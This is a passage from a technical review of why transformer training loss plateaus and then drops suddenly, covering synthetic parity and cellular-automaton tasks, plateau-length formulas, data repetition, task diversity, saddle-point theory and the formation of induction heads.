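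## What makes a plateau longer or shorter

If a plateau lasts until the model learns the right attention pattern, anything that makes the pattern harder to learn should lengthen the plateau, and longer inputs usually do. Less intuitively, repeating training examples can shorten a plateau, and so can adding new kinds of task.

### Longer inputs and harder patterns

Baherwani and colleagues built two synthetic tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern and could vary how hard it was to find. In the linear-map task, the model reads S random bits and then writes S new ones. Each new bit is the parity of its own set of s input bits, which stays the same throughout training. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

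Suppose S = 4, s = 2 and the input is 1, 0, 1, 1. If the first output depends on bits 1 and 3, it is 0, because 1 + 1 is even. If the second depends on bits 2 and 3, it is 1, because 0 + 1 is odd. A model that attends to only one of an output's two bits does no better than guessing, because the other bit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged.

With S = 16 and s = 3, the loss of a one-layer transformer fell in several sudden drops, and the model learned a single output bit at each one. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted together from nearly even attention towards the inputs for that bit. The order and timing of the drops depended on the random starting weights.

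Baherwani and colleagues then varied S and s and gave each model 10,000 steps. With S = 8, the models learned the task for every value of s. With S = 16, they did worst when about half the bits counted. With S = 32, they almost always failed unless s was 1 or 32. The number of possible patterns varies in a similar way. There are 560 ways to pick 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to pick 8, but only one way to pick all 16. There are about 600 million ways to pick 16 bits out of 32.

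A larger s also makes the arithmetic longer, but this seems to add little difficulty. With S = 16 and s = 8, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model given the bonus mentioned earlier to its correct attention scores learned the task in under 1,000.

Their second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A lookup table gives each cell's new colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With two colours, a table might make a cell black only if exactly one neighbour is black. In the main experiment, each sequence had 16 successive rows in four colours and followed one of 256 lookup tables, so the model had to infer from the earlier rows which table applied. To predict a cell, the model needs the same three cells of the previous row however long the rows are.

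With short rows the loss fell smoothly. As the rows grew longer, a plateau appeared and lengthened, and with 512 cells per row no model made progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing attention towards the right three cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length, so longer rows lengthen the plateau by making those cells harder to find. The number of sequences per batch does not explain the effect. Each batch had the same number of tokens, so longer rows meant fewer sequences per step for the biased models too, yet their plateau did not lengthen.

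The number of colours and of lookup tables mostly made no difference to this first plateau, but adding rows at first shortened it and later lengthened it. Two rows of 64 cells show the table applied only 64 times, which is too few to identify which of many tables is in use. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a similar benefit from adding examples to the context. Its model learned in several phases with up to about eight examples, but quickly reached 100% accuracy in a single phase with 16 or more. A longer context thus delays learning when the additional tokens are distractions, but can speed it up when they help to identify the answer.

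### Heads, layers and other architectures

Baherwani and colleagues found that more attention heads improved learning on both of their tasks. They suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one. To separate the effect of the number of heads from that of model size, they kept the total width at 128 and divided it among 1 to 128 heads. Even 128 heads of width one learned the linear map quickly, but such narrow heads learned the cellular automata more slowly, probably because each head in that task also has to carry information about the lookup table.

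The effect of depth depended on the task. One-layer models reliably solved the linear map with S = 16 and s = 3, but models with 8 or 12 layers did not solve it within 10,000 steps. On cellular automata with many lookup tables, deeper models did better. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that batch size and context size predict when induction heads form, and that model size makes no difference.

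MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned mixing of positions that is the same for every input, learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer. It still made progress with 32 bits, where the transformer and five other architectures remained on the initial plateau. The length of a plateau therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task. MLP-Mixer did worse on the cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the three-cell window separately for every position, while attention can represent "the cell above and its neighbours" once for all of them.

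### A formula for the length of the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues derived the length of the plateau for the simplified attention model described earlier. The input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors. The correct output is a fixed matrix times the last vector, so the other vectors are irrelevant. The model has one attention score per position and one weight matrix.

Two numbers describe its progress. One, w, measures how far the weight matrix has moved towards the correct one. The other, a, is the lead of the relevant position's attention score over the rest. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

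$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \lambda\,(1+a), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} \approx \lambda\, w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{B}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

Here B is the number of times the relevant vector appears in the sequence, normally once. At first only w grows, at the rate λ, which is lower for longer sequences and also for higher dimensions, because these spread the signal over more directions. Solving the equations gives the time the loss takes to fall by a fraction ε:

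$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{2B}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon\, T\sqrt{d}}{B}\right)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, the plateau doubles in length when the sequence length T doubles or the dimension d quadruples. In simulations of the simplified model, its length grew as T^0.99 and d^0.49, very close to the predicted exponents of 1 and 0.5.

In standard transformers, the plateau grew with length and dimension, as the formula predicts, but at different rates. In a two-layer transformer with four heads trained with Adam, the exponents were 0.80 for length and 1.29 for dimension. Doubling the dimension made the plateau about 2.4 times as long, whereas the theory predicts 1.4 times. The exponents also changed with the optimiser, the architecture and details of the task. Plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam, and added difficulty slowed it more.

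Zucchet and colleagues also tested associative recall, in which the model reads pairs of tokens and then a query, and must return the token paired with it. An induction head can solve this task. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. They suspect the exponent is so high because an induction head needs two attention patterns in different layers, and a longer sequence makes both harder to find.

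The formula seems to conflict with the linear-map results. It predicts a shorter plateau when more positions are relevant, yet going from one relevant bit to eight made the linear map harder to learn. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, the relevant positions are copies of one another, so attending to any of them helps, whereas a parity depends on all of its bits, so attending to only some of them does not help. Sparsity alone therefore does not determine how hard a pattern is to learn.

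### Repetition in the training data

Repetition within a sequence shortens the plateau in the formula because B copies of the relevant vector start with B times as much attention. Four copies should cut the wait to about a quarter. Repetition across training examples works less directly. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with one particular vector in a share p of the examples. The model learns the correct response to this frequent vector first, which makes attending to the relevant position worthwhile, and the extra attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. The plateau is proportional to

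$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With d = 64, using the same vector in a quarter of the examples roughly halves the length of the plateau. The gain extends to test data without repetition, but it is temporary because the model learns the rarer directions more slowly in the long run.

In associative recall, repetition within the context made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across examples up to twice as soon. Too much repetition taught the model to return the most frequent value in the context. This shortcut often works when the query usually occurs several times in the context, but it fails on test data without repeats. In some runs with heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise only late in training, a pattern that Zucchet and colleagues compare to grokking.

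Repeating a whole dataset can also shorten a plateau. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the parity of 6 bits out of 20, a task with 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs. A simple network without attention needed more than 2,000 steps when every step used all the inputs, and about 1,500 when every step used the same random sample of 16,384. Each step on the sample also took far less computation, so the total computation fell about a hundredfold. Small transformers also learned parity, in-context regression and modular addition faster from repeated data, although for the last two the researchers enlarged the dataset during training so that the models would generalise.

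Liu and colleagues found that training first on a small sample with random labels, then on the large dataset with correct labels, sped up learning about as much as starting with a correctly labeled small sample. Random labels contain no information about the rule, so the small sample probably doesn't help mainly by making the rule easier to learn.

Their explanation concerns the size of the weights in each layer. In a simplified two-layer network, the input weights have to pick out the relevant bits, and their gradient is multiplied by the output weight. The output weight starts very small, so the input weights learn slowly. For the parity of two bits out of d, the gradient that enlarges the output weight is about 1/d on the full data. A random sample of N examples contains accidental imbalances that raise this gradient to about 1/√N, which is larger than 1/d when N is below d². The imbalances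 carry no useful information, but they enlarge the output weight, so the input weights learn faster.

If this is right, adjusting the layers directly should remove the advantage of small datasets, and in the simple networks it did. In transformers, the important adjustment was to the query and key weights. A model trained online on parity did best when these weights started at eight times their usual size, while a model that made 100 passes through a small dataset did best at twice. The larger starting weights narrowed the gap between the two models. Normalising the queries and keys nearly closed the gap for parity but slowed learning in the regression and modular-addition tasks, so no single setting was best for every task.

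Liu and colleagues do not expect to see the effect in most language-model pretraining, partly because web text already contains many near-duplicates. They think it is more likely to appear in structured tasks such as formal reasoning.

### Mixing tasks

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) shortened plateaus by training on more diverse tasks, as they report in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*. Their transformers read input-output pairs that followed a hidden rule, new in each sequence, and predicted the output for the next input. In linear regression, for example, each output was a weighted sum of ten input numbers, and the model had to infer the weights from the pairs. The table shows how many steps the models took to leave the plateau.

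| Task types trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | More than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The batch size stayed the same, so with six task types only a sixth of each batch was linear regression. The model trained on all six left the plateau after training on less than a hundredth as many linear-regression sequences as the model trained on linear regression alone.

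During the plateau, the models used the example pairs to recognise the type of task but not to work out the particular rule. They gave the best answer available without knowing the rule, which is another partial solution. Kim and colleagues propose that the task types share some structure that is slow to learn, and that training on several types makes it easier to learn. To test this, they saved models that had just left the plateau on one task and trained them on another, and the second plateau was shorter.

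The researchers do not know what the common structure is. It is not simply an induction head, because first training a model on a retrieval task that an induction head solves did not noticeably shorten the later plateaus. The effect does not depend on attention either, since it also appeared in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures without attention. The exception was Regbench, a task based on randomly generated formal languages. Adding it shortened the plateaus of the other tasks but not its own.

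In other experiments, more diverse data lengthened the plateau. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, raising the number of tasks from 3 to 18 delayed the next jump in accuracy. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and three other facts. The model soon learned which answers were common, then stayed on a plateau before it began to learn which facts belonged to whom. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

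Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, point out that "task diversity" in this literature can mean either the number of tasks of one type or the number of types. Adding biographies increases the number of items of one type, while Kim and colleagues added types. Kwon and colleagues also analysed why adding types helps, using a simplified attention model and linear regression. They compared rules drawn from one broad group with rules drawn from two narrower, overlapping groups.

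Suppose the hidden weights can vary in 12 independent directions, and two groups each use 8 of them and share 4. If every group has a total variance of 1, a single group that uses all 12 directions gives each a variance of 1/12. An equal mixture of the two smaller groups gives each shared direction a variance of 1/8 and each of the others 1/16, which concentrates the training signal on the shared directions. Kwon and colleagues showed that the model learns the shared directions first and the rest quickly afterwards, so learning the shared directions takes up most of the training time.

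This suggests a way to reconcile the results. Variety shortens a plateau if it gives the model more practice at the part it is stuck on, and lengthens it if it leaves less practice for each item. Biographies all require the same attention pattern, looking back at the person's name, but sharing a pattern is not enough. It helps only when the model has already stored something about that person, which takes repeated encounters, and these become rarer as the number of people grows. Varying both the number of task types and the number of items per type would test this explanation directly.

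Two other results from the biographies fit this explanation. The plateau disappeared when the model received attention patterns from a fully trained copy. It also became shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, with the total number of people unchanged. However, the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly, and it overfitted if too few people dominated. Varying these frequencies during training gave better final results than any fixed frequencies the researchers tried.

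### Tasks with several patterns

Some tasks require several attention patterns, and the loss may plateau before the model learns each one. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, used sequences in which the next token depends on the previous 12. These 12 tokens form three groups of four, with the first group influencing the next token most and the third least. The ideal solution for a one-layer transformer with three heads assigns one head to each group.

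By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the first group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each had its own group. The heads first converged on the strongest pattern, and the model could learn the next one only after a head had moved away from the strongest. Baherwani and colleagues' idea that heads search independently therefore does not hold in general.

How soon a head breaks away depends on how different the heads are initially. When Yüksel and colleagues made the random initial attention weights smaller, learning slowed down. When they set these weights to zero, the heads were identical, received identical updates and never separated, so the model learned only the first pattern. For a simplified version of the task, they proved that heads that start within a small distance δ of each other stay close for at least a time proportional to ln(1/δ). Each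 hundredfold reduction in the initial difference therefore adds the same amount to this minimum time.

The number of separate drops depended on how much the groups differed in importance. When the differences were clear, the loss fell in three stages. If the groups were equally important, the model first learned one at random, then the other two together. Small datasets reduced the number of stages. With 600 training sequences, the model concentrated on the first two groups and nearly ignored the third. A small dataset can stop a model from reaching the later stages of a task, even though training repeatedly on one shortened the plateau in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

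### Factors and their effects

| Factor | Effect on the plateau | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Longer input with more irrelevant tokens | Longer | Cellular automata (Baherwani and colleagues); single relevant token (Zucchet and colleagues) |
| More useful examples in the context | Shorter, up to a point | Cellular automata (Baherwani and colleagues); in-context tasks (*Beyond Induction Heads*) |
| More positions that the model must combine | Longer up to about half of all positions, then shorter | Linear map (Baherwani and colleagues) |
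| Higher input dimension | Longer | Single relevant token (Zucchet and colleagues) |
| More attention heads | Faster learning, if the heads are wide enough | Linear map and cellular automata (Baherwani and colleagues) |
| More layers | Slower learning on one task, faster on the other | Linear map; cellular automata with many lookup tables (Baherwani and colleagues) |
| Repeats of the relevant token in the context | Shorter, with a risk of shortcuts | Single relevant token; associative recall (Zucchet and colleagues) |
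| Repeated passes through a small dataset | Shorter, with a risk of overfitting | Parity, in-context regression, modular addition (Liu and colleagues) |
| More types of task with shared structure | Usually shorter | In-context regression and parity (Kim and colleagues) |
| More items to learn separately | Longer | Invented biographies (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues) |
| Some items much more frequent than others | Shorter, but rare items take longer | Invented biographies (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues) |
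| Smaller differences between heads at the start | Longer wait before later patterns | Three groups of positions (Yüksel and colleagues) |

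## Why parts that depend on each other are learned suddenly

Attention and the layers after it depend on each other. Mutual dependence is enough to produce a plateau and then a sudden drop in the loss, even in a model with only two weights.

### From one weight to three

Start with a single weight a whose correct value is 1, and take ½(1 − a)² as the loss. If the steps are very small, gradient descent behaves like continuous motion, called gradient flow, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. Time is then the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.01 one time unit is 100 steps. The weight follows

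$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1 - a$$

It moves fastest at the beginning, when it is furthest from its target. The loss falls exponentially, with no plateau.

Now let the output be the product of two weights, with the loss ½(1 − ab)². The equations become

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

The speed of each weight now depends on the size of the other. While both are small, both barely move. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

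$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(1-u)$$

The solution is an S-curve. A small u grows exponentially, which at first changes the loss very little. Growth slows as u approaches 1.

Suppose both weights start at 0.01, so their product u starts at 0.0001. The product takes about 3.5 time units to reach a tenth of its target, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405 in that period. The product then takes only 2.2 more time units to reach nine tenths, and the loss falls to 0.005. Halfway through the first period, the loss has fallen by less than 1%, but u, which is an exact progress measure in this model, has already grown 33-fold.

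With three equal factors, each weight follows da/dt = a²(1 − a³). The plateau becomes far longer, while the drop takes about as long as before:

| Factors | Time to reach a tenth of the target, weights starting at 0.01 | The same, weights starting at 0.001 | Time from a tenth to nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 | 2.0 |

Fixing one of the three weights at its final value of 1 turns the model into the two-factor one and cuts the wait from 98 to 3.5. Fixing two removes the plateau.

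### Why small starting weights lengthen the wait

When a and b are both zero, both gradients are zero, although the loss is 0.5. Near that point, the loss is approximately ½ − ab. Increasing both weights together lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it, so the point is a saddle point, not a minimum. A model that starts exactly there never moves, and a model that starts nearby leaves slowly.

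With two factors, making the starting weights ten times smaller adds only 2.3 time units to the wait, because the weights grow exponentially. With three factors, it makes the wait about ten times as long. The loss near zero is roughly ½ − abc, which is flatter than in the two-factor case because changing one or two of the weights has no effect while another is still zero.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds in a class of deep networks. They assumed gradient flow, squared loss and a smooth activation function such as tanh. If the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the others start at ordinary size, the time to leave the first saddle grows as follows:

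$$r=1:\ \text{constant}, \qquad r=2:\ \ln(1/\varepsilon), \qquad r\ge 3:\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$$

The number of small layers determines how strongly the wait depends on ε. Adding layers of ordinary size changes the wait only by a constant factor. The wait is also inversely proportional to the correlation between inputs and target.

The saddle picture fits the experiments by Liu and colleagues in which online training on parity worked best when the query and key weights started unusually large. It also fits the moving-window experiments in which supplying a finished attention pattern removed the plateau. But it would wrongly predict that supplying any finished part helps. Each factor in the toy model is a single number, so a finished factor works whatever values the others have. In the moving-window experiments, however, the finished feed-forward network received vectors it could not use.

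### Vectors that have to find each other

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) credit Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) with attributing S-shaped loss curves to several interacting components. Singh and colleagues extended the earlier toy model from two vectors to three. When they held one vector at its final value throughout training, the model learned faster, but the loss still plateaued. When they held two fixed, the loss fell in a smooth exponential. They then used the same method to look for interacting parts of an induction head.

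Vectors add something that single numbers lack, because a vector can be large and still point in a useless direction. Suppose the target is a table whose entries are aᵢbⱼ, and the model tries to match it with its own vectors **x** and **y**. Under squared loss, **x** follows

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{a}\,(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{y}) - \mathbf{x}\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert^2$$

The first term moves **x** towards the correct direction, in proportion to how well **y** already matches **b**. The second term shrinks **x**. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so the shrinking dominates at first. The loss falls quickly as the useless parts disappear, stays flat while the correct parts are still small, and falls again once the correct parts have grown.

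This reproduces the short early fall in loss that precedes many plateaus. In the moving-window sum, however, the model does more than remove random output early on. It also learns to copy the first output, which is part of the task.

When the target is a sum of several such tables, the components can also compete. Two learned vectors may both grow towards the same target vector until one turns back and grows towards another. This is a tentative explanation for bumps seen in simulations, where the match between learned and target vectors temporarily rose too far and then fell back. The bumps appeared only when there was more than one target. Yüksel and colleagues saw something similar in attention heads, which all converged on the strongest pattern before separating.

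Having many components can also remove the plateau. With 100 dimensions and 100 pairs of learned vectors, plain gradient descent produced no plateau, because some learned vectors always started fairly close to what the target required. With Adam, a plateau reappeared, along with many bumps. These informal trials used a few random starts, but they suggest that a product of parts does not always produce a plateau.

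### One drop or several in linear attention

Attention multiplies weights together, so it might also show this behaviour. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works out how a one-layer attention model without softmax learns in-context linear regression, one of the tasks Kim and colleagues used.

The same model can be written in two ways. In the first, the query and key weights of each head form a single matrix, a common simplification in theoretical work. Each head then contributes a product of two factors, a value weight and this matrix. The model has one unstable fixed point, at zero, and one set of solutions. If the weights start small, they stay near zero for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over their starting size, and then the loss drops once.

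In the second version, the query and key weights are separate, as in real transformers, so each head multiplies three factors. The loss now drops several times, and the order of the drops depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. In one experiment, the inputs had four independent directions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss started at 1 and fell in four steps, one for each direction, beginning with the largest variance. For very long sequences, the theory predicts that the loss after each step will be 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

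At each plateau, the model rests near a saddle point, and one new head starts to grow. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. If v is the value weight of the growing head and λ is the variance of its direction, then for long sequences

$$\frac{dv}{dt} \approx \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3 v^5$$

With λ = 1, this is the three-factor equation from the toy model. The factor λ² causes directions with higher variance to be learned first. From the same start, a direction with variance 0.1 takes about 16 times as long to learn as one with variance 0.4. If training stops on a plateau, the model has a usable partial solution, because it performs regression correctly along the directions it has learned and ignores the rest.

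Zhang and colleagues also gave each head several query-key pairs that share one value weight. With eight directions to learn and one pair per head, the loss had eight plateaus. With two pairs per head, only four were conspicuous, and with four pairs, only two. Once a head's value weight has grown, its remaining pairs receive larger gradients and learn quickly. Another long plateau begins only when the model needs another head. This is direct evidence that the factors depend on each other, because the speed-up comes from a value weight that the model learned without the experimenters' help.

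With softmax restored, the merged version still had one drop and the separate version still had several, although the loss fell slowly between drops instead of staying completely flat. Larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and the largest ones tested produced a smooth exponential fall. Zhang and colleagues note that the starting weights used in practice often lie between these extremes.

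*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* also derives stages from the variances of the inputs. It applies measures inspired by its theory to the sudden appearance of in-context learning and to grokking in modular arithmetic. Such measures can track both processes even if the two delays have different causes.

### Learning one direction at a time

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues kept softmax and still obtained learning in stages. They instead simplified the model by making each attention weight matrix diagonal. Each diagonal entry of the query-key and value-output matrices is then a product of two numbers. While all these products are small, each can grow or stay near zero independently of the others.

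If the starting weights have size α, each stage of training lasts a time proportional to ln(1/α). For nearly all of that time, the weights stay near a saddle point and the loss is flat. They then escape within a time that doesn't depend on α, and at most one new product becomes large. The rank of the attention matrices (the number of independent directions they use) therefore rises by at most one per stage.

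The stages separate because the weights grow exponentially at different rates. Suppose two products are made of weights that start at 0.001, and the weights of the first grow at rate 1 and those of the second at rate ½. After 6.9 time units, the weights of the first have reached about 1, but those of the second have reached only 0.03. If all the weights had started at one millionth, those of the second would be at 0.001 when those of the first reached 1. Smaller starting weights separate the stages more cleanly, and the theorem describes the limit in which the starting weights shrink to zero.

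Attention patterns tend to form late, as they did in the models of Han and Ghoshdastidar and of Zucchet and colleagues. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives the same order for a simplified attention model that starts with small weights. Other weights grow and align first, while the query and key weights stay tiny because their gradient vanishes at zero to first order. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) also finds that query and key weights remain small until a later stage.

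Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained image transformers and GPT-2 with full matrices, ordinary starting weights and Adam, and measured how the attention matrices changed from their starting values. The rank of this change usually rose gradually and stayed low compared with the rank of the starting matrices, and smaller starting weights made the effect clearer. This supports the idea that transformers learn a few directions at a time. It is weaker evidence about plateaus, because the rank can rise gradually while the loss falls smoothly.

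### How far the assumptions reach

The theorem about gradual rank increase doesn't cover the common ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner, or losses such as cross-entropy when nothing stops the weights from growing forever. Most of the plateaus described earlier occurred with cross-entropy, full matrices and initial weights of ordinary size, so the theory shows how such a plateau can arise but doesn't predict its length.

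A more serious difficulty is that this explanation depends on the optimiser. The wait in the toy model occurs entirely because a small gradient means slow movement under gradient flow. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies an optimiser that breaks this link by rescaling each update to a weight matrix so that all the directions in it have equal strength. In linear attention, plain gradient descent learns the heads one by one through a series of saddles, whereas a simplified version of Muon avoids the saddles and learns all the heads together.

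The two-weight model shows why. If both weights moved at a constant speed of 1 regardless of their gradients, the product would take 0.3 time units to reach a tenth of its target and another 0.6 to reach nine tenths. Starting from much smaller weights would barely change these times.

The shortcut hurt generalization on a task in which heads could share a common structure. A two-layer softmax transformer trained with Muon failed on unseen but related data, while one trained with ordinary gradient descent succeeded. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that learning in stages works as a built-in curriculum.

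Adam also compensates for small gradients, because it divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. Yet transformers trained with Adam still have long plateaus. One likely reason is that this typical size includes random variation from batch to batch. When the useful signal is small compared with this noise, most of each step goes in a random direction. If so, the signal's size relative to the noise matters under Adam, rather than its absolute size.

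### A growing signal behind a flat loss

In sparse parity, where the answer is always the parity of the same k out of n random bits, the useful signal is very weak but measurable. As in the linear-map task, finding only some of the relevant bits does not help. With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three, so training might look like a random search for the right one.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task, with fresh examples at every step. They included simple networks with one hidden layer and a simplified transformer, which needed Adam and batches of at least 16 examples. Most error curves had a long plateau and then a rapid fall. The timing was inconsistent with random search in several ways:

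- A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try and becomes steadily less likely to end at any later one. In a million training runs of a small network, none succeeded near the beginning.
- Repeating a run from the same starting weights with different examples gave similar loss curves, while new starting weights gave different ones. Luck in the examples therefore had little influence on when the drop came.
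- Making the network wider should speed up a random search in proportion, since more units search in parallel. The benefit levelled off instead.

The number of steps also grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that depends on k. This is close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of learning methods. Random starting weights are close to a correct solution far too rarely to explain this speed.

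The gradient contains the answer from the first step. To see how, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that parity is a product, and let the correct answer be y = x₁x₂ with five bits in total. Take a single ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise, and set all its weights to 1. If the loss is minus the product of output and answer, the average push on weight i is

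$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}(x_1+\dots+x_5 \ge 0)\,\big]$$

For i = 1, the product y·x₁ is x₂, since x₁ squared is 1. A single bit tends to be positive when the majority is, and the average is 3/16. For i = 3, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which is weakly related to the majority, and the average is −1/16. Training therefore increases the weights of the two relevant bits and decreases the other weights, even though one such unit cannot compute parity and the change can't be seen in its accuracy.

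Barak and colleagues call this difference in strength a Fourier gap. For larger problems, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it in a single step takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With smaller batches, noise hides the gap in any single step, so it has to accumulate over many steps. They tracked this accumulation by recording how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau, and it changed differently when they trained on noise.

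Their proof for ordinary networks requires very large batches and special starting weights, although in experiments even one example per step could be enough. For a simpler network they could describe the whole course of training. It multiplies k weighted sums, each of which reads its own block of n/k bits containing one relevant bit. If all weights start at 1 and the network follows the gradient flow for the loss above, each relevant weight w obeys

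$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{\,k-1}$$

For k = 3, this is the three-factor equation without the term that slows growth near the target. Here the relevant weights start small only in comparison with the combined effect of the irrelevant bits in their blocks, and the error stays near 50% until the weights outgrow that effect. Barak and colleagues proved that for k ≥ 3, the share of training that remains after the error falls below 49% is at most of order (n/k)^(1−k/2). With four blocks of 100 bits each, this bound is one hundredth, up to a constant factor.

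Two of the wider networks, whose units raised their weighted sum to the power k instead of using ReLU, did not have this plateau. Their error fell in a nearly straight line from the start. So the shape of the curve depends on the network as well as the task, even for parity.

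## How induction heads form

Induction heads are a good test of these ideas because full-size language models develop them too. An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, and neither helps the model much until both work.

### The circuit on a short sequence

Suppose a model reads the random tokens A B C A and must predict the next one. Its only clue is that B came after A the first time. A transformer can use that clue in three steps:

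1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's content forward. The hidden state at B now contains both "B" and, separately, "preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A looks for positions marked "preceded by A". It compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key at each earlier position. The best match is B.
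3. The induction head copies the content of the matching position to the output, which raises the score of B as the next token.

Without the first step, the hidden states at B and at the second A have nothing in common, so no head could connect them by content. This is why the circuit normally needs two attention layers.

### The transition in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers throughout training. They showed each model a repeated sequence of random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that came after the current one in the earlier copy and raised the attended token's score. They measured in-context learning in ordinary text by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

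In models with at least two layers, this difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, which makes the typical probability of the correct token about 1.5 times as high, and it then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss had a small bump there, where it fell faster than just before or after. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. The overall loss was already falling before the bump, so only the in-context part of the task had a long plateau before a sudden improvement. The window varies between models, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports later times in newer ones.

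As one would expect, the models became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key **k** at position j with the key at the previous position:

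$$\mathbf{k}_j \;\leftarrow\; s\,\mathbf{k}_j + (1-s)\,\mathbf{k}_{j-1}$$

The model learns the fraction s, between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A, the key at B now contains part of A's key, so a single head can find B without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

The smeared key experiment is valuable evidence because it changes whether and when the circuit forms, whereas removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model now depends on it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Olsson and colleagues ran both experiments. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run the removal test on their largest models, for which they also had data from only 15 points in training.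 They caution that a more general change, such as the model first learning to combine its layers, could produce induction heads and other forms of in-context learning at once.

The transition does not seem to need special training data at the right moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly throughout training. The heads continued to develop even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in the transition window.

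### Guessing among the labels in the context

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied the transition in a network small enough to analyse. The network reads eight items, each followed by a label, and then a target item whose label it must predict. At least one of the eight items belongs to the same class as the target, so the network can find that item and copy its label. It could also memorise which label goes with each class. In the runs used to track the transition, some training sequences used new classes with random labels, so memorising was not enough.

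The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier that chose among 32 labels. Its accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. Reddy suspected that during the slow phase the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random. With L labels in total and N pairs in the context, that raises accuracy from 1/L to 1/N, here from about 3% to 12.5%. Four progress measures supported this:

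| Progress measure | When it rises |
|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is one of the labels in the context | Slow phase |
| Attention from the target to all labels in the context | Slow phase |
| First-layer attention from each token to the previous one | At the jump |
| Second-layer attention from the target to the correct label | At the jump |

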